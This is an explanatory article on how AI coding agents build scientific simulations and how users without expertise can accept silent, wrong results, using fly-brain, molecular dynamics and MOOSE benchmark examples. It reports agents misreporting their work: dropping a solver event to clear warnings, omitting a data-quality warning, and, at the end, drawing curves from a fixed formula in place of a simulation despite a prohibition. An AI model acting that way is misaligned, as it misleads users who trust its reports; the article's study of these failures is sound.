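# Scientific simulations run by AI coding agents: how users without expertise come to believe in false discoveries

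## What happens when a coding agent runs a simulation

A scientific simulation is a computer program that calculates, step by step, how a mathematical model of a system behaves. The method began in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and has since spread to astrophysics, epidemiology, economics and many other fields. Until recently, running a simulation required knowledge of both the field and the software. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, can now do the work. It is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. A person who has never studied a field can ask a question about it in plain English and get back a simulation, a figure and a written result.

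A model of the fly brain shows what goes into such a program. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took the connectome of the fruit fly, which is a map of its neurons and the connections between them, and turned every neuron into a simple electrical unit. The unit's voltage V leaks back towards a resting value, input g from other neurons pushes it up or down, and when V reaches a threshold the neuron fires and starts again. In symbols:

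τ dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + g

The parameters are the fixed numbers in the equation. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, who reused the model to study how flies learn smells, gives a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 and a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds. The starting condition is the state of each neuron when the clock starts, which in this case is rest. Then there is the numerical method, the recipe for moving the clock forward. A computer cannot follow a continuous change, so it takes short steps, 0.1 milliseconds long in Asis's version. The simplest recipe is:

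V(t + Δt) = V(t) + (Δt/τ) × (V_rest − V(t) + g(t))

If a neuron is at −47 millivolts and receives no input, its voltage changes by (0.1/20) × (−5) = −0.025 millivolts in one step. The program updates each of 139,248 neurons 3,000 times to simulate a single 300-millisecond exposure to a smell.

The simulation's output is evidence about the model. It shows that these equations, with these numbers, produce roughly this pattern of firing, since the steps only approximate the true solution. A claim about flies needs a further argument that the model resembles a fly in the respects that matter, which more computing can't provide. The philosopher Eric Winsberg warned for this sort of reason that simulation results are "not automatically reliable". Winsberg preferred to speak of simulation studies, which include choosing the model, coding, plotting, interpreting the results and defending the conclusion.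 A coding agent can carry out the whole simulation pipeline, which is the chain from question to claim that includes the model, inputs, run, analysis and interpretation.

### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how this works in Codex. The program sends the user's request to the language model along with standing instructions and a list of tools, one of which runs commands on the computer. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text, and sends everything to the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. Unless interrupted, the loop stops when the model writes a message instead of requesting another tool, whether or not its answer is right.

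Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In its example of verification, the agent reruns a project's existing tests after a fix. A simulation that the agent has just written has no existing tests, so the agent also has to decide what counts as a check. The same guide advises users to delegate as they would to a capable colleague, without specifying which files to read or which commands to run. This seems sensible for ordinary software, but the details that a user leaves out when asking for a simulation are often scientific choices.

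An expert who asks for a simulation will usually name the quantity to measure and what to compare it with, while a newcomer is more likely to describe something they are curious about. Ben Dichter, who founded a consultancy for neurophysiology software, suggested in The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists ‘vibe code’?* that two phrasings of the same request might lead an agent to use different statistics or settings. He was writing about the models of 2025, but even with better models, nobody can reconstruct why an analysis took the form it did unless somebody keeps the prompts.

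Next the agent chooses software, and with it a set of equations. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of simulations that couple heat, flow and chemical reactions, says a newcomer has to get the governing equations, the division of space and time into steps, the solver settings and the boundary conditions right at the same time. A run can finish normally with any of these wrong. An expert also knows what a simulator leaves out. The fly-brain model passes signals only through chemical synapses, but some neurons in a real fly are also coupled electrically. When Asis first ran smells through the model, 44 of these electrically coupled neurons merged every smell into one response. Asis recognised this as an artefact, a pattern produced by the method and not by the thing studied, because flies can tell smells apart.

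The agent next writes the input file, which holds the numbers for the simulation. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids whose input has ten sections, from the mesh and the materials to the schedule of events. They point out that written requests often leave choices open, and that experts fill these in with the conventional values of their field. On one representative task, Claude Code with some added GEOS documentation and checks took about five minutes to reach the quality that a domain expert new to GEOS reached in about three hours. A newcomer to the software also encounters the choices one by one during those three hours.

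Some of these choices affect the results a good deal. Asis dropped every connection made of fewer than five synapses. Lowering that cutoff to one more than doubled the main learning effect and made it appear in a second class of neurons. Readers can find this out because Asis published a table of every hand-set component, with reasons. The user of a coding agent has no such table unless somebody asks for one, and even then it may be incomplete. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes an agent system for GEOS that logs each default value its fixed rules supply. The log omits the values that the language model wrote, because nothing in the finished file marks where they came from.

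The first run often fails, and the agent reads the error message and tries a repair. While developing their system, Taverniers and colleagues had it regenerate a whole input file to remove some warnings about scheduled events. The warnings went away, but the new file lacked the event that starts the solver, so the program quit before computing anything. An empty run is easy to notice, but removing a smaller feature to get past an error can leave a simulation that runs to the end and models a different problem. Repairs can also change earlier steps of a project. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) describes an agent changing the script for the second step after the eighth has already used its output, so that the final result is out of date and the researcher doesn't know. An expert debugging by hand would know about each of these edits because they would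 have made it themselves.

The agent finishes by plotting the results and writing a report. Programmers often design a simulation's graphics to look like the output of a scientific instrument, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, makes the program appear to be measuring something. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight projects in which scientists had agents repair, rewrite or extend research software. The problems they found included changed numerical defaults and cases that the new code silently skipped. The paper concludes that plausible-looking output is very weak evidence of correctness, and that an agent's own judgement that a task is complete is not reliable either. These were retrospective reports by people who chose to contribute them, so they don't provide a failure rate. The contributors mostly had an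 older program to compare with, which a newcomer with a new question does not have.

Claude Code keeps a record of these decisions by writing each message, command and result to a file on the user's computer. In its current default mode, though, a classifier screens most actions for risk instead of asking the user to approve them, so a user can go through a whole project without looking at one. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes who does what when researchers delegate in this way. The agent codes, analyses and drafts under human direction, and the human remains responsible for quality control. This division assumes that the human is able to check the work. Barnes, an astronomer, estimates that an agent can write thousands of working lines in minutes and that validating them can take days or weeks, even for someone who knows what to look for.

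### Words for what can go wrong and what can be checked

Some of the most common failures are silent, meaning that the run ends without an error message and gives a plausible but wrong result. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulation of moving atoms for which the user has asked for a time step of 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). A step of 1 femtosecond only wastes computer time, and a step of 10 crashes the program, but a step of 3 lets the run finish with corrupted thermodynamics. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 41–60% of the input files that ran, depending on the language model, solved a different problem from the intended one.

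Engineers verify a simulation by checking that its code solves the intended equations accurately, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements of the real system. A simulation can pass either check and fail the other. In Asis's model, a weakened synapse recovers 1% of its remaining loss per trial, so 74.0% of the weakening (0.99³⁰) should remain after 30 idle trials. The simulation gave 74.0%. As Asis says, this match is a test of the code, not a discovery about memory. Shiu and colleagues validated their model in living flies. The model predicted that activating each of 11 cell types would make a fly extend its feeding tube, and when the researchers activated those cell types with light, 10 of the 11 did.

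A claimed effect also needs a baseline, a result to compare it with. After training, Asis's neurons fired at 0.3 spikes a second in response to the punished smell, which is hard to interpret without knowing that they fired at 11.3 before. One kind of baseline is a null model, a version of the system with the supposed cause removed or scrambled. Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections in their model. Simulated sugar activated a feeding neuron in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled wiring, which is good evidence that the wiring was responsible.

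A positive control is a case with a known answer, run to check whether the pipeline finds it. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar, and the model recovered all ten. If it had found only two, a negative result for a neuron whose response was unknown would have been very weak evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to sugar.

### The example project

The following project is invented. No such study exists, and its numbers are there to calculate with.

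A user with no training in neuroscience has heard that the wiring of a fly's brain is public, and asks a coding agent whether a simulated piece of it "tells two smells apart". The agent finds the FlyWire connectome, the whole-brain map described in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which anyone can download or query from a program. It picks 200 of the roughly 139,000 neurons and decides which of them receive input for each smell, and how much. It then runs the simulation 100 times for each smell, randomly varying the input so that the runs differ, and records how the neurons fire.

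To find out whether the firing differs between the smells, the agent uses a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to label new ones. It trains 20 variants on 160 of the 200 runs and tests each on the other 40. The best variant labels 26 of the 40 correctly, or 65%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. The user, whose only decision in the whole project was what to ask, receives a report with a methods paragraph and a figure, in which the agent states that the simulated circuit distinguishes the two smells at above-chance accuracy.

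Specialists also use AI for parts of this work. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a fly simulation, used Claude models to generate portions of the code and the figures, which the researchers then reviewed and edited. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) used Claude for literature search, drafting and code.

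The agents of late 2026 are very capable at this kind of work, and even earlier models were strong. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code running Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of tasks right across 54 published papers, fixing broken code without help. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (2026), Mishra-Sharma, an Anthropic researcher working outside their own field, had the same model build a solver for the physics of the early universe in a few days. The solver's main outputs came within one per cent of the standard program's, though not in every regime, and the agent spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

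## Inputs the agent chooses without grounds

The question in the example project, whether a simulated piece of a fly's brain tells two smells apart, contains no numbers. Before running anything, the agent has to decide how long a time step lasts, how strongly one synapse pushes the next neuron, which neurons each smell drives and how fast they fire. It also has to decide what input the 200 neurons receive from the rest of the brain, which it has left out. A simulation of atoms requires similar choices, including the force field (the formulas and constants for the forces between atoms), the temperature control, and the boundary conditions, which determine what happens to an atom at the edge of the simulated box.

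Detailed requests also leave some inputs unspecified. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026), Lie, Møyner and colleagues describe an agent they built to set up simulations of oil and water underground. One request specified the grid, the rock layers, the seven wells and the amount of water to inject, and told the agent to consult the user on important decisions. The agent asked about porosity, viscosity, density, starting conditions and more, and proposed a default for each. Asking is good, but it helps most when the user can judge the proposals. This user rejected the agent's constant porosity and asked for one that varied through the rock, but a newcomer would probably have accepted the constant.

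The same agent made another choice without flagging it. Its code called a simulator function that treats fluids as compressible by default, so compressibility never entered the agent's log of assumptions. A second agent, rebuilding the model from a formal report that didn't mention compressibility, set it to zero. Both runs finished normally, but in the first the water spread through the oil in a mixed pattern, and in the second it sank and ran along the bottom layer. By contrast, the log in Taverniers and colleagues' system recorded the defaults but omitted what the language model wrote.

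Besides using defaults, an agent can borrow a value that is common practice in a different setting, or adjust a value until the output looks right. People do this too. Lie and colleagues cite a comparison in which 18 teams simulated the same carbon dioxide store from an unusually detailed description. The teams' unreported setup choices affected the results at least as much as their documented computational choices. Copying a published method doesn't fully solve the problem. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes (2026) rebuilt a published simulation in which language models play a game of agreeing on a name. When the rebuilt version left out one easily overlooked instruction, the share of runs that settled on the name the models favour individually rose from 0.35 to 1.00.

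### Measured values, numerical settings and free values

Inputs differ in what could justify them. Some are measured quantities, such as the number of synapses between two fly neurons or the spacing of atoms in a niobium crystal. Each has a correct value, within some error, that an agent can look up.

Numerical settings, such as the time step, have no counterpart in the fly or the liquid, but the mathematics of the method limits them. For example, many simulations of liquids surround the box with copies of itself to avoid having edges, and ignore some of the forces beyond a cutoff distance. *From GROMACS Molecular Dynamics Simulations to Electronic Absorption Spectra* (Picarelli, Raffaini and Tommasini, 2026) explains that the box must then be more than twice as wide as the cutoff, or a molecule can interact with its own copy. The usual way to check a numerical setting is to tighten it until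 the answer stops changing. In *Addressing Dynamics at Catalytic Heterogeneous Interfaces with DFT-MD*, nitrogen simulated with a loose tolerance in the force calculation had the correct average temperature of 300 kelvin, but its molecules had almost stopped vibrating. Checking only the temperature would have missed the error. The tolerance had to be a hundred times tighter before the energy was shared properly among the different motions.

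A free value is an input that neither a measurement nor a numerical rule determines, but in an agent's input file it looks the same as a measured one. The fly connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strongly each one acts, so synaptic strength is a free value in the fly-brain model. *From perception to valence*, a study of how flies come to find sweetness attractive, deliberately varied this value and also stimulated the neurons at rates from 10 to 200 spikes a second.

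### Why a time step of 3 femtoseconds fails silently

In the earlier example of moving atoms, a time step of 3 femtoseconds is too long to follow the fastest motion in the system, usually the stretching of a bond to a hydrogen atom. Picarelli and colleagues put its frequency at about 10¹⁴ vibrations a second, so one vibration takes about 10 femtoseconds and a 3-femtosecond step samples it only about three times.

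The effect is easy to calculate if the bond is a simple spring. At a steady temperature, a spring's kinetic energy (from motion) and potential energy (from stretching) are equal on average. With velocity Verlet, a standard method for moving atoms forward in time, the ratio between them becomes:

kinetic energy / potential energy = 1 − (πΔt/T)²

Here Δt is the time step and T is the period of the vibration. For a period of 10 femtoseconds this gives:

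| Time step (femtoseconds) | Steps per vibration | Kinetic / potential energy (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | none, because the vibration grows without limit |

The ratio reaches zero at a time step of about 3.2 femtoseconds. Above that the simulation blows up, but just below it the simulation keeps running. A thermostat, the part of the program that controls temperature, measures only kinetic energy. If it holds the bond's kinetic energy at the right level with a 3-femtosecond step, the bond stores about nine times too much potential energy. The exact error will differ because real bonds aren't perfect springs and a thermostat usually acts on all the atoms together, but the reported temperature can still look normal.

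Whether a time step of 2 femtoseconds is acceptable depends on the rest of the setup. Picarelli and colleagues recommend it only when the program holds the fastest bonds rigid. Park and colleagues gave their agents a procedure that uses 2 femtoseconds while hydrogen temporarily has the mass of tritium, which is three times heavier and vibrates more slowly. The procedure then goes back to 1 femtosecond. *The ELBA Force Field for Coarse-Grain Modeling of Lipid Membranes* reports tests of steps from 5 to 20 femtoseconds and uses 15, because its model merges groups of atoms into single, heavier particles. An agent could find any of these numbers in a respectable paper and copy it into a simulation where it is wrong.

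Even the time step that experts conventionally use can be doubtful. Researchers have simulated rigid water molecules with a step of 2 femtoseconds for more than four decades. *Consequences of the failure of equipartition* (Asthagiri, Valiya Parambathu and Beck, 2025) reports that the water's volume grew as the step increased from 0.5 to 4 femtoseconds. Different methods of controlling temperature and pressure gave the same volume only at 0.5 femtoseconds. Shortening the step from 2 to 0.5 femtoseconds also changed the calculated energy between a small protein and the surrounding water by more than the reported energy of folding that protein.

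An expert may still have a good reason to use a long time step. The simulations in *Surface phase transitions and crystal habits of ice in the atmosphere* used 3 femtoseconds because they had to cover large surfaces for a long time. The researchers checked that energy stayed constant and warned that their transition temperatures could be off by 1 or 2 kelvin. An agent can choose the same time step without having a reason for it, checking the energy or estimating the error.

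### How often agents get inputs wrong

Park and colleagues sort an agent's errors by their consequences. A benign error, such as a shorter time step than the user requested, leaves the result valid. A loud error, such as setting the temperature to 3,000 kelvin instead of 300, crashes the program or gives an absurd result. Silent errors (the silent failures described earlier) can be found only by reading the script, the researchers say.

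Their system, Paimon, divides a simulation among several agents. They had it calculate how fast lithium ions move through battery fluids 30 times. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors, four had silent errors and none had loud ones. A single GPT-5 agent with the same instructions and tools made silent errors in 12 of 30 runs and a loud error in one. In one of Paimon's silent errors, the agent didn't report that the data fell slightly short of the required quality, though it gave this warning in three other runs. The user had asked for a "quick" simulation, which may have played a part.

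All of these agents had an expert-written procedure that specified the system size, time steps and durations. The error rates therefore measure how often agents depart from good values they were given, whereas a newcomer's agent also has to find those values. However, GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and later models do better. On Park and colleagues' hardest script-writing task, moving to GPT-5.4 raised the pass rate from 34% to 64%, and in the five scripts that experts graded, the only serious errors left were loud rather than silent.

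Agents also have more trouble when a request contains more conditions that have to fit together. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, asked eight models to write scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used program for simulating atoms. Each model made ten attempts at each of three tasks:

| Task | Fully correct scripts |
|---|---|
| Hold an aluminium crystal at room temperature and pressure | 58 of 80 |
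| Heat a nickel crystal steadily from 300 to 2,500 kelvin | 23 of 80 |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 kilometres a second | 1 of 80 |

Most of the projectile scripts wouldn't run, so the user could tell something was wrong. But of the 11 that ran as written, only one was correct (a program rather than an expert graded nine of the 11). Some scripts contained placeholder values, such as a crystal spacing of 1 ångström, when niobium's is about 3.3. Others gave the projectile's speed as 2000, which is right in metres per second. But the script's units were ångströms per picosecond, so the value should have been 20, and the projectile would have moved a hundred times too fast.

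These models wrote each script in one go and could not run it. Holbrook and colleagues then gave Claude Code a tool that checks the script's syntax and runs its first ten steps. Five of six scripts were fully correct, including one for the projectile. The sixth passed every automatic check, although the model had multiplied by the crystal spacing one time too many and made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction. An expert found the error by reviewing the script, and a picture of the system would also have shown it.

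Requests that make no physical sense are a harder problem. NVIDIA tested 45 simulation pipelines that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with the company's ALCHEMI Toolkit. NVIDIA was testing its own product, but it reported some unflattering results. The agents never questioned whether the property they were asked to calculate was meaningful. In an earlier trial, every agent agreed to measure how lithium ions diffuse through a perfect crystal of lithium fluoride, where the ions move too slowly to measure in the time simulated. The agents had no web access, so they couldn't look this up. NVIDIA advises users to ask explicitly for a check of the premise.

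The same test included an example of a borrowed habit. When the request for the diffusion of liquid lithium didn't mention temperature control, the agents kept a Langevin thermostat running during the measurement. This thermostat uses friction and random kicks to bring a liquid to the right temperature, but the friction also slows diffusion. At 800 kelvin the result was 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ square centimetres a second, compared with 4.32 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ in runs without the thermostat. NVIDIA describes the slower figures as statistically impeccable, and only a comparison with experiment showed they were wrong. Asking for a measurement at constant energy fixed every script, but a newcomer wouldn't know to ask for one. For a better-known problem, the stiffness and atomic spacing of silicon, the agents' pipelines gave the same values to the last digit, and these matched the accepted calculations.

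### The fly that walked

The choice of which parts of a model to stimulate is also an input, and it can determine the result. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of a simulated fly walking to food, grooming and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. The brain was Shiu and colleagues' model. A few of its neurons steered a published model of the fly's body, in which controllers trained to imitate real flies produced the leg movements. The company had to set how strongly each sense drove the brain and how strongly the brain drove the body, and it says these values were "somewhat arbitrarily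 chosen by hand".

In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist who is not a neuroscientist describes rebuilding part of this on a laptop in about three days. The hobbyist joined the published brain code to the same body model and "vibe-coded" much of the rest, which usually means describing the code to an AI and having it write it. The simulated fly shuffled forwards while its sugar-sensing neurons were active, so the hobbyist at first believed that it was choosing to walk towards sugar. But the hobbyist had also included direct stimulation of P9, a type of neuron that makes the body walk forwards, without paying attention to what it did.

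The hobbyist thought that the company's fly worked in the same way, but Eon Systems doesn't mention P9 and says that it took forward speed from another type of neuron, oDN1. Since Eon hasn't published the code that joins the brain to the body, the explanation is established only for the rebuild. Two more runs of the rebuild would have tested the claim about sugar, one with sugar and no P9 stimulation and one with P9 stimulation and no sugar. Even passing these tests wouldn't show how much the fly's own wiring contributes, because another team made a simulated fly body walk using a worm's connectome, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

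### How one free value can reverse a conclusion

Suppose the agent in the example project wants to find out which smell makes a single output neuron fire. Under a steady input of g millivolts, the neuron's voltage settles at −52 + g. Its threshold is −45, so it fires if g is more than 7. The neurons that carry each smell fire at r spikes a second, and nobody has measured r for this circuit. Suppose also that smell A gives the output neuron an input of 0.12r millivolts and smell B gives it 0.08r. Smell A also gives an inhibitory neuron an input of 0.07r. The inhibitory neuron fires when its input is more than 7 millivolts, which happens when r is above 100, and it then reduces the output neuron's input by 8 millivolts.

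| r (spikes a second) | Input from A | Input from B | The output neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.8 | 3.2 | neither |
| 80 | 9.6 | 6.4 | A only |
| 95 | 11.4 | 7.6 | both |
| 120 | 6.4 | 9.6 | B only |
| 160 | 11.2 | 12.8 | both |

All these rates are within the range that *From perception to valence* covered. An agent that happened to pick 80 would report a neuron tuned to smell A, and one that picked 120 would report the opposite. Running either simulation a thousand times would not reveal the problem, because every run would use the same r.

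A model with k free values can often match k observed features exactly, whether or not it is right, so tuning those values until the output matches something known is not as safe as it may seem. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is p × c + q, where c is the number of connections that carry the smell to it, p is the strength of each connection and q is its background rate. Real flies show 20 spikes a second for smell A and 10 for smell B. If the wiring has three connections for A and one for B, p = 5 and q = 5 give a perfect match. If somebody scrambles the wiring so that A has five connections and B has one, p = 2.5 and q = 7.5 also give a perfect match, so the match is not evidence that the wiring is right.

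Testing a third smell, C, that was not used in the tuning can distinguish the two models. If C has two connections in the real wiring and five in the scrambled version, the models predict 15 and 20 spikes a second respectively, and a measurement can show that at least one of them is wrong. A perfect match to A and B would be evidence for a model only if the tuning could have failed to produce it, for example because it needed an impossible value such as a negative background rate. Shiu and colleagues were in a much stronger position because their model had one free value, for synaptic strength, and made many predictions that could be tested in living flies.

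Counting k in an agent's project is hard because the finished script contains only the last version of the simulation. The agent tunes a free value when it reruns the simulation with a new stimulus strength because the first figure looked flat, or when it drops a neuron that behaves oddly.

### Listing the inputs and sweeping them

The remedy starts with a table of every input and its source. Part of one for the example project might look like this:

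| Input | Value | Source | Range to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses between each pair of neurons | from the data file | measured, FlyWire connectome | counts from another fly |
| Resting voltage | −52 millivolts | published fly-brain model, original measurement not yet traced | −55 to −49 |
| Time step | 0.1 milliseconds | numerical setting | 0.05 and 0.025 |
| Fewest synapses that count as a connection | 5 | copied from Asis | 1 to 10 |
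| Firing rate of the smell neurons | 80 spikes a second | none | 10 to 200 |
| Neurons that each smell drives | 10 per smell | none, the agent picked them | other sets of smell neurons |

An entry of "none" shows the user where the result depends on a guess. The table also has to include values the agent never considered. Lie and colleagues suggest that the agent keep a checklist of every setting a simulator fills in by default, and either log each one or ask the user to confirm it. Having the program print the settings it used is safer than relying on the agent to recall them.

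The next step is a sensitivity sweep, which means rerunning the whole simulation pipeline with different inputs to see whether the conclusion holds. Measured values need to vary only within their measurement error. The agent halves a numerical setting such as the time step until the result stops changing. Free values should cover their whole plausible range, and the user should have the agent set that range before seeing any results, because choosing it afterwards is another form of tuning.

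Changing one input at a time takes only 25 runs for six inputs with five values each, but it can miss a reversal in the result that happens only when two inputs change together. Trying every combination would take 15,625 runs, so a common compromise is to run a few hundred combinations chosen at random. A coding agent can write and run such a sweep with little extra effort from the user.

In the example above, a sweep would show that the neuron responds only to smell A when r is between about 58 and 87 spikes a second. This is a much narrower claim than "this neuron detects smell A", and from it the user can see which measurement to look for in the literature. If recordings from real flies put the rate at 70, r becomes a measured value and the claim has some support. But a sweep changes only the inputs, so a result can be stable across the whole range and still be false if the equations are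 wrong.

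## Simulations that run but compute the wrong thing

The solver, the part of a simulation program that does the calculating, returns numbers for any complete and correctly written problem, even if it isn't the one the user meant to solve. A run that finishes without crashing is therefore little evidence that the simulation computed the right thing.

A mistake in the model neuron from the fly brain can easily go unnoticed. In its equation, τ dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + g, the term in brackets is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. If the agent writes (V − V_rest) by mistake, the leak pushes the voltage away from rest instead. With a steady input of 5 millivolts, the correct neuron settles at −47 millivolts, below its threshold of −45, and never fires. The incorrect one reaches the threshold after 17.5 milliseconds, resets and starts again, firing about 57 times a second. An error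 like this often makes the numbers grow until the program fails, but here the reset after each spike keeps them in range, so the user sees what looks like a neuron responding to a smell.

### How a run goes wrong without an error message

A single wrong or missing term can make a simulation compute the wrong thing without stopping it from running. Song and colleagues showed this by simulating a substance spreading through a plate with a hole in it. They made five faulty input files, each with one change. In one, the edge of the hole absorbed the substance instead of blocking it. The others left out the source, made the plate uniform, calculated a steady state instead of a change over time, or started from the wrong concentration. All five ran to completion and produced a plausible map.

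Agents make such mistakes even when they have the right equations. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the calculations in published physics papers. In a task about atoms in a strong laser field, the agent described the equations correctly in its notes but reversed a condition in the code, which excluded the main ways for an electron to escape. In a task about laser pulses, the code skipped a reordering step before the Fourier transform that turns a list of frequencies into a signal over time. This put the pulse 500 femtoseconds from its correct position, outside the period the task asked about.

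An agent can also replace a hard model with an easier one from a textbook. One PRBench task required solving the Skyrme–Hartree–Fock equations for an atomic nucleus. In these equations, each proton and neutron moves in a field created by all the others, so the program has to keep recalculating the field until it matches the one the particles produce. The agent instead solved the Schrödinger equation for a single particle in a fixed field. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei came out reasonably well, so someone who checked only the sizes would have found nothing wrong. But the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the task allowed an error of 0.5 million.

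Mismatched conventions are harder to see because each half of the code can be correct by itself. The equations in a PRBench paper on quarks used the quark mass. The agent switched to a modern version that uses a quantity called κ instead. It later mistook the paper's symbol k for κ, but k stood for the string tension, which describes the force holding quarks together.

A simulation with the right equations and conventions can still give wrong results if its grid is too coarse. Two of the files that Song and colleagues collected used the correct equations for a chemical that reacts away within about 0.3 millimetres, but their grid spacings were 1 and 2 millimetres. Their results differed from the expert's by about 100%. The expert's grids were even coarser, so neither set of results was reliable.

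### MooseBench and its verifier

Song and colleagues' figure of 41–60%, mentioned earlier, comes from MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests. The requests are for MOOSE, a widely used program for problems such as heat flow, stress in solids and flow through porous rock. They describe the physics in ordinary technical language, and each comes with an input file written by an expert as a reference. Three models wrote one file per request in a single attempt, without running anything:

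| Model | Files that ran (of 220) | Ran but violated the reference | Ran and passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |

The remaining files that ran contained something the verifier could not classify as right or wrong. Of the 180 files with violations, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 had a wrong boundary condition, and 30 had a wrong or missing term. Some files had more than one of these errors.

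Song and colleagues solved the files for 98 of the requests and compared the solutions with the expert's. Of the 63 violating files they could compare, 56 were off by more than 1%, and the typical error was nearly twice the size of the correct answer. Only 6 of the 48 files that passed every check were off by more than 1%.

Newer models did not reliably do better. In a second test, where each model first wrote down the equations it intended to use, GPT-6 Sol still violated the reference in 68% of the files that ran, and GPT-6.1 Terra in 30%. The GPT models answered without their usual step-by-step reasoning, so these are error rates for quick first drafts. An agent would normally run the file and revise it, but that may not help much with this kind of error. When the researchers showed five GPT models the log from running their file and asked for a correction, the average score for matching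 the reference changed by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The verifier uses no language model and doesn't run the simulation. It relies on the fact that MOOSE builds an equation by adding up terms, each of which has its own named entry in the input file. A file for a heated block of metal could contain these three:

| Entry in the file | Term it adds |
|---|---|
| HeatConductionTimeDerivative | ρc ∂T/∂t, for the heat that the metal stores |
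| HeatConduction | −∇·(k∇T), for the heat that flows through it |
| HeatSource | −q, for the heat that something supplies |

Here T is the temperature, ρ the density, c the heat capacity and k the conductivity. MOOSE sets the sum to zero, which gives the heat equation, ρc ∂T/∂t = ∇·(k∇T) + q. Without the third entry, the file describes a block with no heat source, which is an equally valid problem. If the file has no condition for one of the block's edges, MOOSE treats that edge as insulated and still runs the simulation.

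The verifier uses a table to look up which terms each MOOSE entry adds to the equation. From these terms it reconstructs the whole equation, including the coefficients, the boundary and initial conditions, and whether the problem changes over time. It then compares each item with the reference and marks it as satisfied, violated or unresolved. In one GPT-5.4 file, for example, it found a coefficient of 1 for the spread of heat where the specification had 30.

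Song and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the expert files. They made 962 harmless changes, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two that add up to the same thing. The verifier's verdict stayed the same for all 962, whereas a plain comparison of entries and values raised 742 false alarms. They also made 1,313 harmful changes, such as deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier accepted none of the harmful changes. It flagged 1,286, marked 9 as unresolved and could not reconstruct an equation for the other 18.

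This is a very good result for a check that takes no simulation time, but the verifier needs a correct statement of the intended problem. When Song and colleagues replaced the expert's file with the model's own reading of the request, GPT-5.4 mini's files got worse in 35 cases. In 28 of these, the model followed the verifier's report and introduced new errors because its reading of the request was wrong. A user without expertise has no expert file and can't easily tell whether the agent's reading is right. The method also depends on software whose input names every term in the equation. If an agent writes its own solver in Python, someone has to work out the equation from the code.

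### Rebuilding published results

The requests in MooseBench specify the physics. Tests based on published papers leave more for the agent to work out, but they also let the agent run its code and try again.

PRBench contains 30 tasks, which more than 20 research groups at Peking University drew from published papers and first reproduced themselves. Qiu and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the agent program OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Minimax 2.7. Each combination attempted every task three times. No run achieved a full reproduction, which required scoring above 90% for understanding the method, for the code, for the accuracy of the data and for completeness. Codex came closest, averaging 78% for understanding the method but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. A fluent description of the method is therefore poor evidence that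 the code implements it.

In a task on quantum magnets, the agent could not get the full method working, so its plotting scripts drew decay curves from a formula with fixed numbers instead of from a simulation. The instructions had forbidden this. The output files still had the right format.

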